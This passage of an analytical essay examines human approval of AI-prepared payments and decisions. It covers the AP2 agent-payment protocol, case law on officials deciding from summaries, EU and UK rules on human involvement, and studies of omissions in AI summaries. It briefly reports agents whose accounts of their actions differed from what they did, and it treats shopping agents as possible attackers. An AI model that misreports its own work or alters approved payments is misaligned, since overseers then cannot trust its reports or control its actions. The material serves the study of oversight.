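Dynamic linking assumes a person is there to approve each payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for AI agents that make purchases, also covers payments made while the buyer is away. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, because the language model that handles its communications may alter them.

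The protocol records consent in signed documents called mandates. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay. Both contain a hash of the merchant's signed list of the items and their price, which is called the checkout. Unlike dynamic linking, this makes it possible to detect whether the agent swapped one £40 item for another from the same shop.

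If the buyer is present, the purchase works like this:

1. The merchant signs the checkout and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent prepares the two mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model behind it.
3. The buyer sees the exact purchase there and approves it, and the trusted surface returns the signed mandates.
4. The company that holds her card details checks the Payment Mandate and releases a payment credential.
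5. The merchant recomputes the hash of the checkout, compares it with the one in the Checkout Mandate, and refuses the order if they differ.

If the buyer will be absent when the agent pays, she approves limits instead of a specific purchase. Worldline's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a payment company's guide to an earlier version, gives the example of someone who wants limited-edition trainers from a particular shop as soon as they go on sale, if they cost less than €250. Under the current version, she approves "open" mandates that contain such limits and the agent's public key. When the trainers go on sale, the agent signs the "closed" mandates for the actual purchase with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the purchase meets every limit relevant to them.

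| | Buyer present | Buyer absent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval object | The exact purchase and payment | Limits on a future purchase |
| Who signs for the final purchase | The buyer | The agent |
| What the merchant and payment companies check | The buyer's signature and the hash | The agent's signature, the hash and the limits |
| What the record can show | She approved this purchase | The purchase fell within limits she approved |

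Many different purchases fit an open mandate, just as many fit "Pay the March invoice," but the mandate's boundaries are exact and software enforces them. The buyer has still approved every purchase within those boundaries, not only the one she had in mind. If she forgot to specify a shoe size, the agent could buy the wrong size, and the record would show that it acted within its authority.

In AP2, the agent also turns what the buyer wants into limits, and the protocol doesn't specify how. The buyer protects herself by reading the limits on the trusted surface before signing, but she will notice a price that is too high more readily than a missing limit.

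Two other features weaken the record. AP2 accepts a signature from a listed agent provider in place of the buyer's own, so the evidence depends on whether the provider obtained her approval properly. The protocol also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the previous attempt was rejected, which is meant to stop it from buying three pairs of trainers with one approval. Since the agent may be an attacker, it would be safer for the payment companies to track used mandates themselves than to rely on the agent to follow this rule.

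AP2's first design used an Intent Mandate for an absent buyer's conditions, a Cart Mandate for the exact items, and a Payment Mandate. PayPal explained that the merchant signed the cart to guarantee that it would fulfil the order, and the user signed to approve the order. Further work on the standard is moving to AP2 working groups in FIDO, an industry alliance that develops passwordless login.

A limit of €250 is not a specific amount, so a purchase made in the buyer's absence fits awkwardly with Article 5. The new EU text does let a payer authenticate once for recurring transfers that the payee requests, if their agreement sets out the frequency, the amounts and the circumstances in which the amounts can vary. That would suit a monthly flour bill better than a one-off purchase of trainers chosen by the buyer's own agent.

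### An exact approval of the wrong payment

Binding proves that the bank made the payment the manager approved, but she may not have understood it, and it may have been wrong. It would protect the £900 overpayment from alteration just as it would the right amount. If the agent took the new account from the fraudulent email before asking for her approval, the phone shows 9026, and her approval is valid for the thief's account. The approval-screen experiment also tied each approval to the action's exact details, and reviewers still let unsafe requests through.

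The software could add a hash of the contract to the record that she signs. This would prove that nobody had changed the contract since, but not that she had opened it. AP2 has the same limit. According to its specification, verified mandates can serve as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". Even if the trusted surface worked correctly, a court would learn what was on the screen but not whether the buyer read it.

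Changing a payment is hard when its approval is tied to the amount and payee, so fraudsters often do better by persuading the payer to approve the wrong payment. *The Third Payment Services Directive And Payment Services Regulation*, an article by the law firm Matheson on Mondaq, reports a material rise in such scams since the current EU rules took effect in 2018.

What the approval covered also helps decide who bears the loss. Under the new regulation, as The Paypers describes it, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A customer who authorised the payment has a right to a refund if the fraudster posed as her own bank and she quickly told the bank and the police. Investment and romance scams do not qualify. The bakery would not qualify either, because the right is for consumers and the fraudster posed as a supplier. The Council of the European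 Union text also treats a payment as correctly executed if it went to the account number on the order. If that number was wrong, the bank only has to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

As another safeguard, banks in the euro area have had to check since October 2025 whether the payee's name matches the account number on euro transfers, and tell the payer if it doesn't. The new regulation will extend the check to all credit transfers, probably from mid-2029. If the bakery banked in the euro area, its manager would learn that 9026 did not belong to the mill, unless the thief had opened the account in the mill's name. She could still go ahead, because the rules do not allow the check to prevent a payer from authorising a transfer.

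Businesses that submit payments through automated channels may opt out of the name check. They may also agree that the bank will run it only after they have authorised a batch. In that case the bank can pay without asking again if the name matches or almost matches, or if a technical fault prevents the check. A business would be most likely to use an agent in these channels, and a firm that opts out loses a warning that is independent of what the agent wrote.

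## Courts and statutes on deciding from someone else's summary

A bank can check a payment against its approval by matching just the amount and the payee. A decision to cancel a visa or grant land may rest on hundreds of pages, and the official who signs it has often read only a short brief that staff prepared. Courts in the United States, Australia and England worked out when such decisions are lawful long before AI could write the brief.

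### "The one who decides must hear"

In 1930 the US Department of Agriculture began an inquiry into the fees that agents charged for selling livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. Three years later the Secretary of Agriculture ordered lower maximum fees. The law required a "full hearing" first, and the agents sued, alleging that he had not given them one. They said he had neither heard nor read the evidence or the arguments, and knew only what his staff had told him.

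In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court held that an order by the Secretary of Agriculture would be invalid if an assistant had considered the evidence and the Secretary had not. "The one who decides must hear," wrote Chief Justice Hughes. An examiner could take the evidence and competent subordinates could sift and analyse it, but the Secretary himself had to consider the evidence that justified his order. The Court also refused to treat the Secretary's own account of the procedure as conclusive, so the agents challenging the order could try to prove that he had not considered the evidence.

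The Secretary then explained in the lower court that he had dipped into the record, taken home the agents' written arguments and a transcript of the oral ones, and discussed the proposed findings with his officials. The Supreme Court did not fault this way of studying the case. But in a second ruling, also called *Morgan v. United States* (1938), it declared the order void because the agents had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. Officials who had argued against the agents had drafted the findings, and the agents had not seen the findings before the Secretary signed.

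The Secretary set new fees for the disputed years, during which a court had held more than half a million dollars of the agents' money. At the next trial, the agents' lawyers questioned him at length about how he had studied a record of 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits, and why he had disregarded an official's memorandum in their favour. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court wrote that he "should never have been subjected to this examination". Nobody may cross-examine a judge about how he reached a judgment, and the Court thought officials with a similar task deserved the same respect.

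American law therefore requires the decider to consider the evidence but makes it hard to find out whether he did. Courts have since allowed officials to be questioned about how they decided in exceptional cases, for example where there is strong evidence of bad faith. The staff who cancelled the humanities grants had to testify, and their answers were a large part of why the government lost the case. Software logs of the documents an official opened could provide evidence without anyone having to ask him what he was thinking.

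### A uranium deposit missing from the summary

Australia's leading case began with a mining company that was vague about the location of its uranium. Wentworth's *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend Ltd* (1986), a law journal note, sets out the facts. Under a 1976 law, a commissioner held public inquiries into Aboriginal groups' claims to land in the Northern Territory, then reported to the minister on who the traditional owners were and any harm a grant might do to others.

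Peko-Wallsend had found a rich deposit, Ranger 68, on land that one group claimed. Its witness gave the inquiry the impression that the deposit lay near the centre of an exploration area, when it was in the eastern corner. The commissioner recommended granting land that included that corner, and thought the harm to the company would be limited because most of its prospects lay elsewhere.

The company then told the minister the true location and asked him to leave that land out of the grant. He put off the decision and left office. The company contacted his successor, who soon left office after a change of government in March 1983. The third minister, Clyde Holding, received a departmental summary of outstanding claims. It mentioned neither the deposit nor the company's letters, and he approved the grant.

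In 1986 the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, unanimously ruled against him. Its reasoning had four main steps:

1. The minister had to consider the commissioner's comments on harm. The law did not say so expressly, but Parliament would hardly have required the comments if the minister could ignore them.
2. The comments rested on a wrong location, so he also had to consider information that corrected them.
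3. His department had that information, and the law treated what the department knew as known to the minister.
4. He had therefore failed to consider something he was bound to consider, although he had never heard of it.

Chief Justice Gibbs accepted that a minister cannot read everything and may rely on a summary, which may leave out trivial facts. But a decision is unlawful if the minister relies entirely on a summary that omits a fact he must consider and that "cannot be dismissed as insignificant or insubstantial".

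Under this test, an omission is material only if the missing fact could have changed the decision and the law required the decider to consider it. If both conditions are met, the minister's good faith does not save the decision.

The ruling did not oblige the minister to side with the company. Justice Mason wrote that it was generally for the minister to decide how much weight a matter deserved. Justice Brennan went further. He thought the minister could have refused to consider the deposit's location, because the company had given no adequate reason for withholding it from the inquiry, or could have decided that the deposit made no difference to his policy. But the minister had to make one of those choices, and he could not tell from the summary that there was a choice to make.

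### What English ministers must be told

In an English case, health shops challenged the British government's ban on kava-kava, a herbal remedy people take for anxiety. The government had imposed the ban through an order on medicines and a set of regulations on food, which different ministers signed. The shops challenged both, arguing that the ministers had decided without knowing that a leading expert, Professor Ernst, opposed the ban and had published an analysis of the research to support his view.

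The government replied that the responsible civil servants knew about Ernst, and that the law treated their knowledge as the ministers' own. The first court accepted this, but the Court of Appeal rejected it in 2005. Casemine's *National Association of Health Stores & Anor v. Department of Health*, a summary on a legal database, explains that under a principle dating from 1943, a civil servant may take a decision in the minister's name, but a minister who takes the decision personally is not treated as knowing what the civil servant knows. Ministers need not know every detail, but they must know or be told enough to take everything legally relevant into account.

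The health shops still lost because the court found that ministers' ignorance of the research did not invalidate the ban. The minister who signed the medicines order knew that Ernst disagreed and had a summary of his objections, so she or he did not need to read the analysis itself.

Neither the English nor the Australian court let a minister rely on the department's knowledge of something the minister should have known but didn't. The courts seem to disagree about whether a minister knows what the department knows, but the argument served different purposes in the two countries. In Australia, a mining company used it against the government, to show that the minister had ignored something in his own files. In England, the government used it as a defence.

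The English judges, who had urged ministers to be cautious about relying on summaries, were also unhappy at having to judge the briefing from a description. Both sides had agreed to rely on the government's account, but the judges wrote that they would have required the document itself. *National Association of Health Stores and Another v Department of Health*, a digest that quotes the judgment, gives their reason, which is that what an honest witness makes of a document is "frequently not what the court makes of it".

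### Seven minutes between two signatures

An approval can be invalid even if the summary was accurate, when the decider had no time to think about what it said. On the afternoon of 14 December 2016, Australia's Federal Court set aside the immigration minister's decisions to cancel two men's visas and ordered their immediate release from detention. Officials did not release them, and about four hours later the minister cancelled both visas again.

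*Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017), a Federal Court of Australia case, concerned the cancellation of two men's visas. Mr Carrascalao had come from East Timor aged seven and had lived in Australia for 41 years. Mr Taulahi had come from Tonga aged 12 and had a wife and two young daughters, all Australian citizens. The minister relied on both men's links to motorcycle gangs and, in Mr Carrascalao's case, on a conviction for assault. The law let the minister cancel the visas without hearing from the men first, but only if he made the decision personally.

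According to Migration Alliance (2017), an association of Australian migration agents, more than 700 pages of material reached the minister's office less than an hour before the new decisions. The minister would have had to read a page about every five seconds to finish it. He signed the two cancellations seven minutes apart.

The court set aside both visa cancellations because it required an "active intellectual process" directed at the merits of each case and found that the minister had not had time for one. He already knew both cases, having cancelled the same visas before, and some of the attachments concerned general policy. He also argued, reasonably, that he was entitled to rely on his department's summaries, and the court accepted that ministers may use summaries that are accurate and sufficiently full.

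The judges wrote that a court should not lightly make such a finding, and that the person challenging the decision has to provide clear evidence for it. They did not treat a short time as proof in itself. The men had emails, documents and officials' sworn statements showing what had happened that evening. The minister gave no evidence about how he had spent the time.

His silence mattered because of a 1996 case that the judges discussed at length. In that case, an earlier minister claimed to have considered public submissions on an Aboriginal heritage site. Reading them would have taken days that he did not have, and his adviser could say only that the minister normally read everything. The court inferred that he had not read them, partly because he chose not to testify. Unlike the American stockyards ruling, this approach lets judges look closely at what an official did without making him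 testify.

Donnelly (2018) agrees that the minister had not properly considered the two cases as a whole, but finds it paradoxical that the court also went to some lengths to show that the minister had engaged in an active intellectual process on part of his justification. This criticism shows a difficulty with using time as evidence of consideration. A minister may spend ten minutes thinking hard about one point and no time on the others, and the signature would look the same as if every point had been considered.

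### Reading 28 pages instead of 213

In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), the High Court of Australia had to decide whether a minister may read only the summary. The case concerned an American citizen who had lost his visa on character grounds and asked the minister to restore it. He and his supporters sent letters from his partner and children, prison course certificates, and a parole board's finding that he "would not present an unacceptable risk" to the community.

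The department sent the minister all of this, along with a summary and a draft statement of reasons for refusing. The minister read only the summary and the draft, and signed. As proof of the decision, the government produced a photograph of a ring binder, open at the signed page, on the lap of someone sitting in a car.

| | Carrascalao (2017) | McQueen (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Material behind the decision | More than 700 pages for two men | 213 pages for one man |
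| What the minister had time for or read | Less than an hour for everything | A 13-page summary and 15 pages of draft reasons |
| Main complaint | He could not have considered the cases properly | He had not read the man's own submissions |
| Result | Cancellations set aside | Refusal upheld |

Two lower courts had ruled for McQueen. They thought a plea for mercy is meant to persuade, and a summary weakens it. McQueen had written by hand that nothing mattered more to him than raising his children, and a reader might get a different impression from his handwritten words than from an official's paraphrase. The decision also affected his liberty, and no tribunal could reconsider it on the merits.

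The High Court agreed that a reader's impression might differ, but all seven judges held that this did not make the decision unlawful. A minister may rely on a summary alone if it is accurate and contains "a full account of the essential content". The judges also pointed out that the lower courts had never made clear how much reading would be enough, despite accepting that the minister did not have to read every word.

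McQueen did not identify any false statement in the summary or any submission it had left out. He relied on differences in detail, tone and handwriting, which two of the judges wrote would not normally matter. They said the person challenging the decision must identify what the summary lacked and why it was important.

In his signed reasons, the minister said he had considered McQueen's documents. The High Court accepted that this was untrue, but the refusal stood. A minister may adopt reasons that officials drafted, provided they are his real reasons, and in another 2017 case the Federal Court of Australia dismissed an appeal over a minister signing such drafts unchanged. A standard statement that an official has read the file is therefore poor evidence that he did.

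The High Court kept three qualifications from the Carrascalao ruling:

- A materially deficient summary may lead a court to infer that the whole process was improper.
- A summary may be unsuitable for a substantive argument that loses its force when shortened.
- If the summary advises the minister to look at a particular document, he must at least consider whether to do so.

Parliament can also require more than a summary. In a 1995 case, the law obliged a minister to consider a report "and any representations attached to the report". Chief Justice Black of the Federal Court thought that some representations could be summarised, but that the minister would need to read others personally, such as one that contained photographs. Justice Burchett added that a minister may get help in finding out what the documents contain but cannot simply rely on other people's view of what they are worth.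 An AI that lists the facts of a case gives the kind of help Burchett allowed, but if it also describes the evidence as weak, it is offering an opinion that the minister cannot simply rely on.

### When no official chose the omission

None of these cases involved AI, but the test for a material omission applies easily to AI summaries. In the Australian case, the grant was invalid because the minister had not weighed the uranium deposit. The company did not have to prove that an official had hidden the deposit, or even been careless. A department could therefore hardly defend a decision by showing that a language model had left out a material fact. The 2026 ruling on the humanities grants supports this, since it treated ChatGPT's reasons as the government's own.

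In the invented asylum case, the summary omits the disappearance of the claimant's brother. According to the 2026 legal opinion on the Home Office's tools, a caseworker must consider all the material facts. The disappearance is plainly one of them. If she refuses the claim after reading only the summary, the refusal has the same defect as the Australian land grant. If she also reads the transcript and takes the disappearance into account, the omission does no legal harm.

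The courts' reasons for allowing summaries apply less well to AI summaries. Brennan justified summaries by the pressure on ministers' time and by the department's job of analysing the material for them. That arrangement relies on an accountable official having read the file when the minister has not. An asylum caseworker has no such official. Reading the transcript is her job, and if she reads only the AI's summary, perhaps nobody deciding the claim has read the whole account.

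A government lawyer could answer that the McQueen judges asked whether the summary was accurate and complete, not who wrote it. Two of them wrote that preparing a summary is not part of exercising the minister's power, so using an AI to prepare one need not mean handing over the decision. This is a good answer when the summary is accurate and complete, but a department cannot know that without checking, and checks on the Home Office's tool found many summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete.

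Asylum claimants also have a harder time proving an omission. McQueen could compare the summary with the 213 pages, but asylum claimants receive only the transcript of their interview, so they cannot meet the burden that the Australian judges described. The English judges' insistence on the original briefing suggests a remedy. Departments should keep each AI summary exactly as the official saw it and disclose it when someone challenges the decision.

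A court can also ask a human author why a fact is missing, but an AI's later explanation would be new text rather than a recollection. This difference matters less for the material-omission test, where the reason for the omission is irrelevant, than when a claimant wants to show that the whole process was improper or the department needs to find every other case with the same fault.

The rulings also deal with one brief at a time, but one model may summarise tens of thousands of files and leave out the same kind of fact in many of them. Each claimant would still have to show that his own summary omitted something important. A challenge to the tool itself would need another basis, such as the duty to take reasonable steps to be informed, which the 2026 opinion relies on.

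### European data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling

Legislators have asked whether a human really took the decision, rather than whether an official's information was good enough. The best-known rule is Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

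Article 22 makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. For contracts and consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The article does not mention source material, so a single human step between the machine and the outcome might seem enough to avoid the rule.

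Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, a "token gesture" does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. Although the guidelines do not bind courts, they come close to requiring the reviewer to see the source, because someone who knows only the AI's summary has not considered all the relevant data.

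In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, which calculates scores that predict how likely people are to repay a loan. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrets, and argued that it merely supplied information while the bank made the decision.

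The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost every case. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the woman would have no effective way to learn how the score was produced, because SCHUFA would have no duty to explain it and the bank would not know.

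The SCHUFA ruling makes it risky to rely on a person who could overrule the machine but almost never does. It does not require the bank's employee to look at the customer's financial records, and the Court did not specify how often or how closely a bank must follow the score before it "draws strongly" on it. An AI that recommends refusing an application would be close to SCHUFA's position if staff nearly always follow such advice. A tool that only summarises an interview is further from it, because a summary without a recommendation can lead to either outcome, though what the summary omits may still decide the result.

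In February 2025 the same court ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a contract worth about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that disclosing a complex formula would not be enough. If the credit agency claimed that the details were trade secrets, it had to give them to the authority or court, which would weigh the competing interests. The ruling helps people find errors in the information a machine used about them, but it does not oblige the person approving the decision to look for those errors.

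### "Meaningful human involvement" in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the EU, then rewrote the one on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, in force since February 2026, define a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person.

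The Act also loosened the rules, so organisations may now take most significant decisions by machine alone, as long as they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data such as health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. Asylum claims contain a lot of such data, so whether a caseworker's involvement is meaningful could determine which rules apply.

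The definition doesn't expressly require the person to see the source. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, goes further in its guidance on AI. It expects reviewers to consider all the available input data, weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, and take other factors into account. It also expects them to be active rather than routinely apply the recommendation, and to have the authority and competence to go against it. The regulator wrote this guidance under the old wording, but it fits the new one well.

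A caseworker who read only an AI summary would struggle to meet that standard, because the input data is the interview transcript, which they haven't read. So would a doctor who signed a batch of insurance refusals based on billing codes. The American state laws that require an insurer's clinician to consider the patient's history impose a similar requirement through legislation. In Britain it remains guidance, which a court may consider but need not follow, though the Act lets ministers make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

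### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and stop the system. Organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

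Article 14 mostly gives overseers powers over the AI's output. It does not say they must have access to the source, but a court might decide that effective oversight implies it, because an overseer cannot know whether to override a summary without something to compare it with. The article's most specific checking duty covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with an exception for policing, border control and asylum where the law considers the requirement disproportionate.

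Summarising tools may also escape the high-risk category. The Act lists AI that helps authorities examine asylum applications as high-risk, but exempts systems that pose no significant risk because, for example, they perform only "a preparatory task to an assessment". A provider could argue that summarising an interview is such a task. But the exemption applies only if the system does not materially influence the outcome, and a summary that replaces the transcript could have that influence in every case. Systems that profile people also cannot use the exemption.

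Article 14 does not yet apply. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in fields such as asylum, credit and public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products such as medical devices.

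## Whether serious decisions should require the source

Courts accept decisions made from a summary if the summary is accurate and complete enough, and the EU's AI Act does not expressly require an overseer to see more. Organisations that use AI to prepare decisions therefore have to settle for themselves when the approver must open the source material. They can choose among four approaches:

- Full reading: the approver reads the source material and the exact action every time. Norris stated this rule for asylum caseworkers in the answer that Parallel Parliament republished. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, take a similar view of patient records. They think a doctor who is short of time can start from an AI summary but should not use it in place of the chart.
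- Linked summaries: the approver works from a summary in which every statement links to the passage behind it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) develops this approach for lawyers who check summaries of witness testimony.
- Automatic gates: software settles the clear cases and sends people the uncertain ones. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software design, recommends letting routine work proceed and pausing where human judgement matters, for example before an irreversible action.
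- Sampling: people approve from summaries, and specialists check some of them afterwards. The Home Office relies heavily on this in practice, whatever its rule says, because its quality checks would not show whether a caseworker had read the transcript.

The choice depends on how often summaries are wrong, how often a reader would notice, and what a mistake costs.

### Invention, omission and overstatement

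In the hypothetical asylum case, a man says that police came to his house twice and took his brother away on the second visit. An AI summary could add that the man himself was arrested, omit the brother, or overstate the two visits as "police regularly come to his home".

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, measured overstatement in 4,900 summaries by ten language models. They looked for claims that dropped a number or other limit on a finding, moved it from the past tense to the present, or turned it into a recommendation. Such claims appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of those abstracts. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, 80 of its summaries contained them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the count was 31, and 24 with the stricter prompt. For full articles,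 the odds that an AI summary contained such a claim were nearly five times those for summaries by experts at a medical journal.

Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original had made the broader claims, not whether the claims were true. They ran their last tests in March 2025, but the Home Office's tool still uses GPT-4o. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated sweeping scientific claims more highly than either laypeople or scientists did, and suggests this as one cause of the problem. The paper advises caution with ChatGPT-5 too.

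AI models now invent things less often. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing in 75 long answers about cancer research papers. With so few answers, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 4 per cent. Both models did leave things out, and Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted more than the smaller, cheaper models.

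The remaining factual errors are often small. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found wrong dates, events in the wrong order and inferences the record did not support. In an asylum case, a wrong date can make a truthful claimant seem to contradict himself. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) found that human summaries were still more informative and faithful than AI ones when evaluators looked past fluent writing.

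Omission now looks like the largest problem. Kahl and colleagues collected comments from ten physicians on 147 AI summaries of patient records. The comments included 46 complaints of missing information and five of invented or wrong information. One summary left out that the patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although this was in a note it covered. The tool used a 2023 version of GPT-4 that could process only a few notes at once.

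*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) found many omissions in summaries by a later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its system uses a small model, trained on 5,000 past hospital stays, to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a doctor would include in a summary. For each new stay, the system picks the 100 most likely sentences, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them. Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked gaps in each of 25 summaries, and at least one of them confirmed an average of 5.6 per summary as clinically meaningful. That average would be lower if both had to agree, and perhaps higher if they had reviewed more than ten. Lin and colleagues did not count what doctors' own summaries of the same stays left out.

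Newer models may omit less, but a summary has to leave something out, and choosing well requires knowing which facts will matter to the decision.

Asking another AI to look for gaps helps only a little. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, AI reviewers compared a correct medical note with a flawed copy. They scored the flawed copy lower in 79 to 94 per cent of cases when it contained added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The reviewers did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one, but even the best method flagged only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions.

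The summary itself can also answer a fixed list of questions. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* describes summaries for heart-failure patients that do this and link key details to the source documents. In a pilot, physicians who used them often finished reviewing the record faster and were no less accurate. If asylum summaries had to answer "Has anyone harmed the claimant's relatives?", the AI would have to either mention the brother or wrongly state that the man had reported no such harm. A false statement would give the caseworker something to check against the transcript, which an omission does not.

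### What human readers miss

Requiring people to read the source helps only if they notice what the summary got wrong, and people who write their own summaries make mistakes too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* compared 98 clinician-written notes from two collections with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of about 7 per note in one collection and 11 in the other. More than half of the discrepancies in the larger collection were missing facts, though some of these are not mistakes, because a concise note leaves out facts on purpose. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, reviewers found 12 inaccuracies in clinicians' summaries of simulated patient records and 11 in AI-written ones.

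Asylum decisions were poor before the AI summaries came into use. *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, a blog post by therandomarchivist that argues for a stricter system, quotes figures from the inspector's report. A Home Office team reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum from August and September 2025. It found that 37 rested on too little evidence and were "likely to be incorrect".

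Some of that evidence was probably never in the transcript, so a caseworker would not find it even by reading every page. More than 80 per cent of caseworkers said the two hours allowed for an interview were not enough, and inspectors found cases in which interviewers had asked claimants to keep their answers short and had not explored important facts.

### What a full reading costs

The rule from the maze experiments needs one more factor here, because readers miss some errors. Reading the source pays when

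chance of a material error × chance that reading catches it × loss from the error > cost of reading

In the pilot, each asylum summary saved caseworkers 23 minutes, so going back to reading the transcript would add 23 minutes per case. In later checks, specialists failed 45 of 203 summaries. If readers noticed every fault, they would spend 23 × 203 ÷ 45, or about 104 minutes, for each faulty summary they found. This failure rate is pessimistic. The figure would be higher if the rate were lower or if readers missed some faults.

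| Share of summaries that are faulty | Readers notice every fault | Readers notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 22% (first review since the rollout) | 1 h 44 min | 3 h 28 min |
| 15% (failures that second reviewers confirmed) | 2 h 36 min | 5 h 11 min |
| 9% (pilot) | 4 h 16 min | 8 h 31 min |

A faulty summary may not lead to a wrong decision, because the missing fact may not affect the outcome, the caseworker may remember it from the interview, or other evidence may supply it. Nobody has measured how often faulty summaries do lead to wrong decisions, so the rate has to be assumed. Suppose one faulty summary in 20 does, readers notice half the faults, and a caseworker's time costs £30 an hour. Preventing one wrong decision then takes about 69 hours of reading and costs about £2,100. If only one faulty summary in 200 led to a wrong decision, the cost would be about £21,000.

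Even the higher figure seems a reasonable amount of time to spend to avoid sending someone back to persecution. The total is also modest for a government department. At 115,394 decisions a year, 23 minutes each comes to about 44,000 hours, the work of fewer than 30 full-time caseworkers. By comparison, 882 caseworkers left between April 2024 and May 2025, according to the inspector's figures.

The calculation comes out differently for the person who has to do the reading, because she bears the cost and someone else bears most of the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, model a worker who decides whether to give a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. In their illustrative case, the AI gets 65 per cent of tasks right and the worker alone gets 75 per cent. When the worker catches an error, she redoes the task and succeeds 75 per cent of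 the time, so the overall success rate is

0.65 + 0.35 × share of errors caught × 0.75

She has to catch 38 per cent of the AI's errors to match her unaided work. In the planted-error study of replies to patients, at most 7 of the 20 doctors (35 per cent) caught any given error.

In the model, workers who are poor at checking, or who lose little when a task fails, may rationally skip a check their employer would want. A tiny difference in ability can separate those who check from those who don't. The employer's calculation can also conflict with the public interest. An insurer that counts only its own money gains from a wrong refusal, so this calculation would never lead it to open the file.

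### When to check an agent

When an agent carries out a task in many steps, users also have to decide when to check its work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people supervise agents. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it had done. In one case, the list of actions gave 4 July as the chosen travel date, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

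When the result was wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, looked for the first wrong step, told the agent how to correct it and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a model that schedules checks to minimise the total time this takes. For each possible next check, it adds up:

1. the time the user needs to confirm the work so far
2. the expected time for the remaining steps, if everything so far is right
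3. the time to find, correct and redo the work if something is wrong, weighted by the chance that the first error occurred at each step.

The model works backwards from the final check and finds the schedule with the lowest expected time. One test task had eight shopping steps, each with an 87.5 per cent chance of success. The agent would get all eight right 34 per cent of the time, so someone who checked only at the end would usually find a mistake and might have to redo nearly everything.

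Zhou and colleagues compared this schedule with a single check at the end, using 48 people and simulated agents. Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5 per cent, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. They cut the time by about 29 per cent when the agent made its mistake early, but made the task slightly longer when the mistake came late.

The model counts only time, which makes it unsuitable for serious decisions as it stands. Sending £18,000 to the wrong account would count the same as putting the wrong item in a shopping basket if both took 20 seconds to redo. The model also assumes that a user who checks a step can tell whether it is right, but the eight people failed to identify the error in 5 of their 40 trials.

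Zhou and colleagues suggest adding money and risk to the costs, and requiring some checks for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. For the bakery's payment, the check would have to come immediately before the bank sends the money, because checking later would not recover it.

### Lawyers must check the cases they cite

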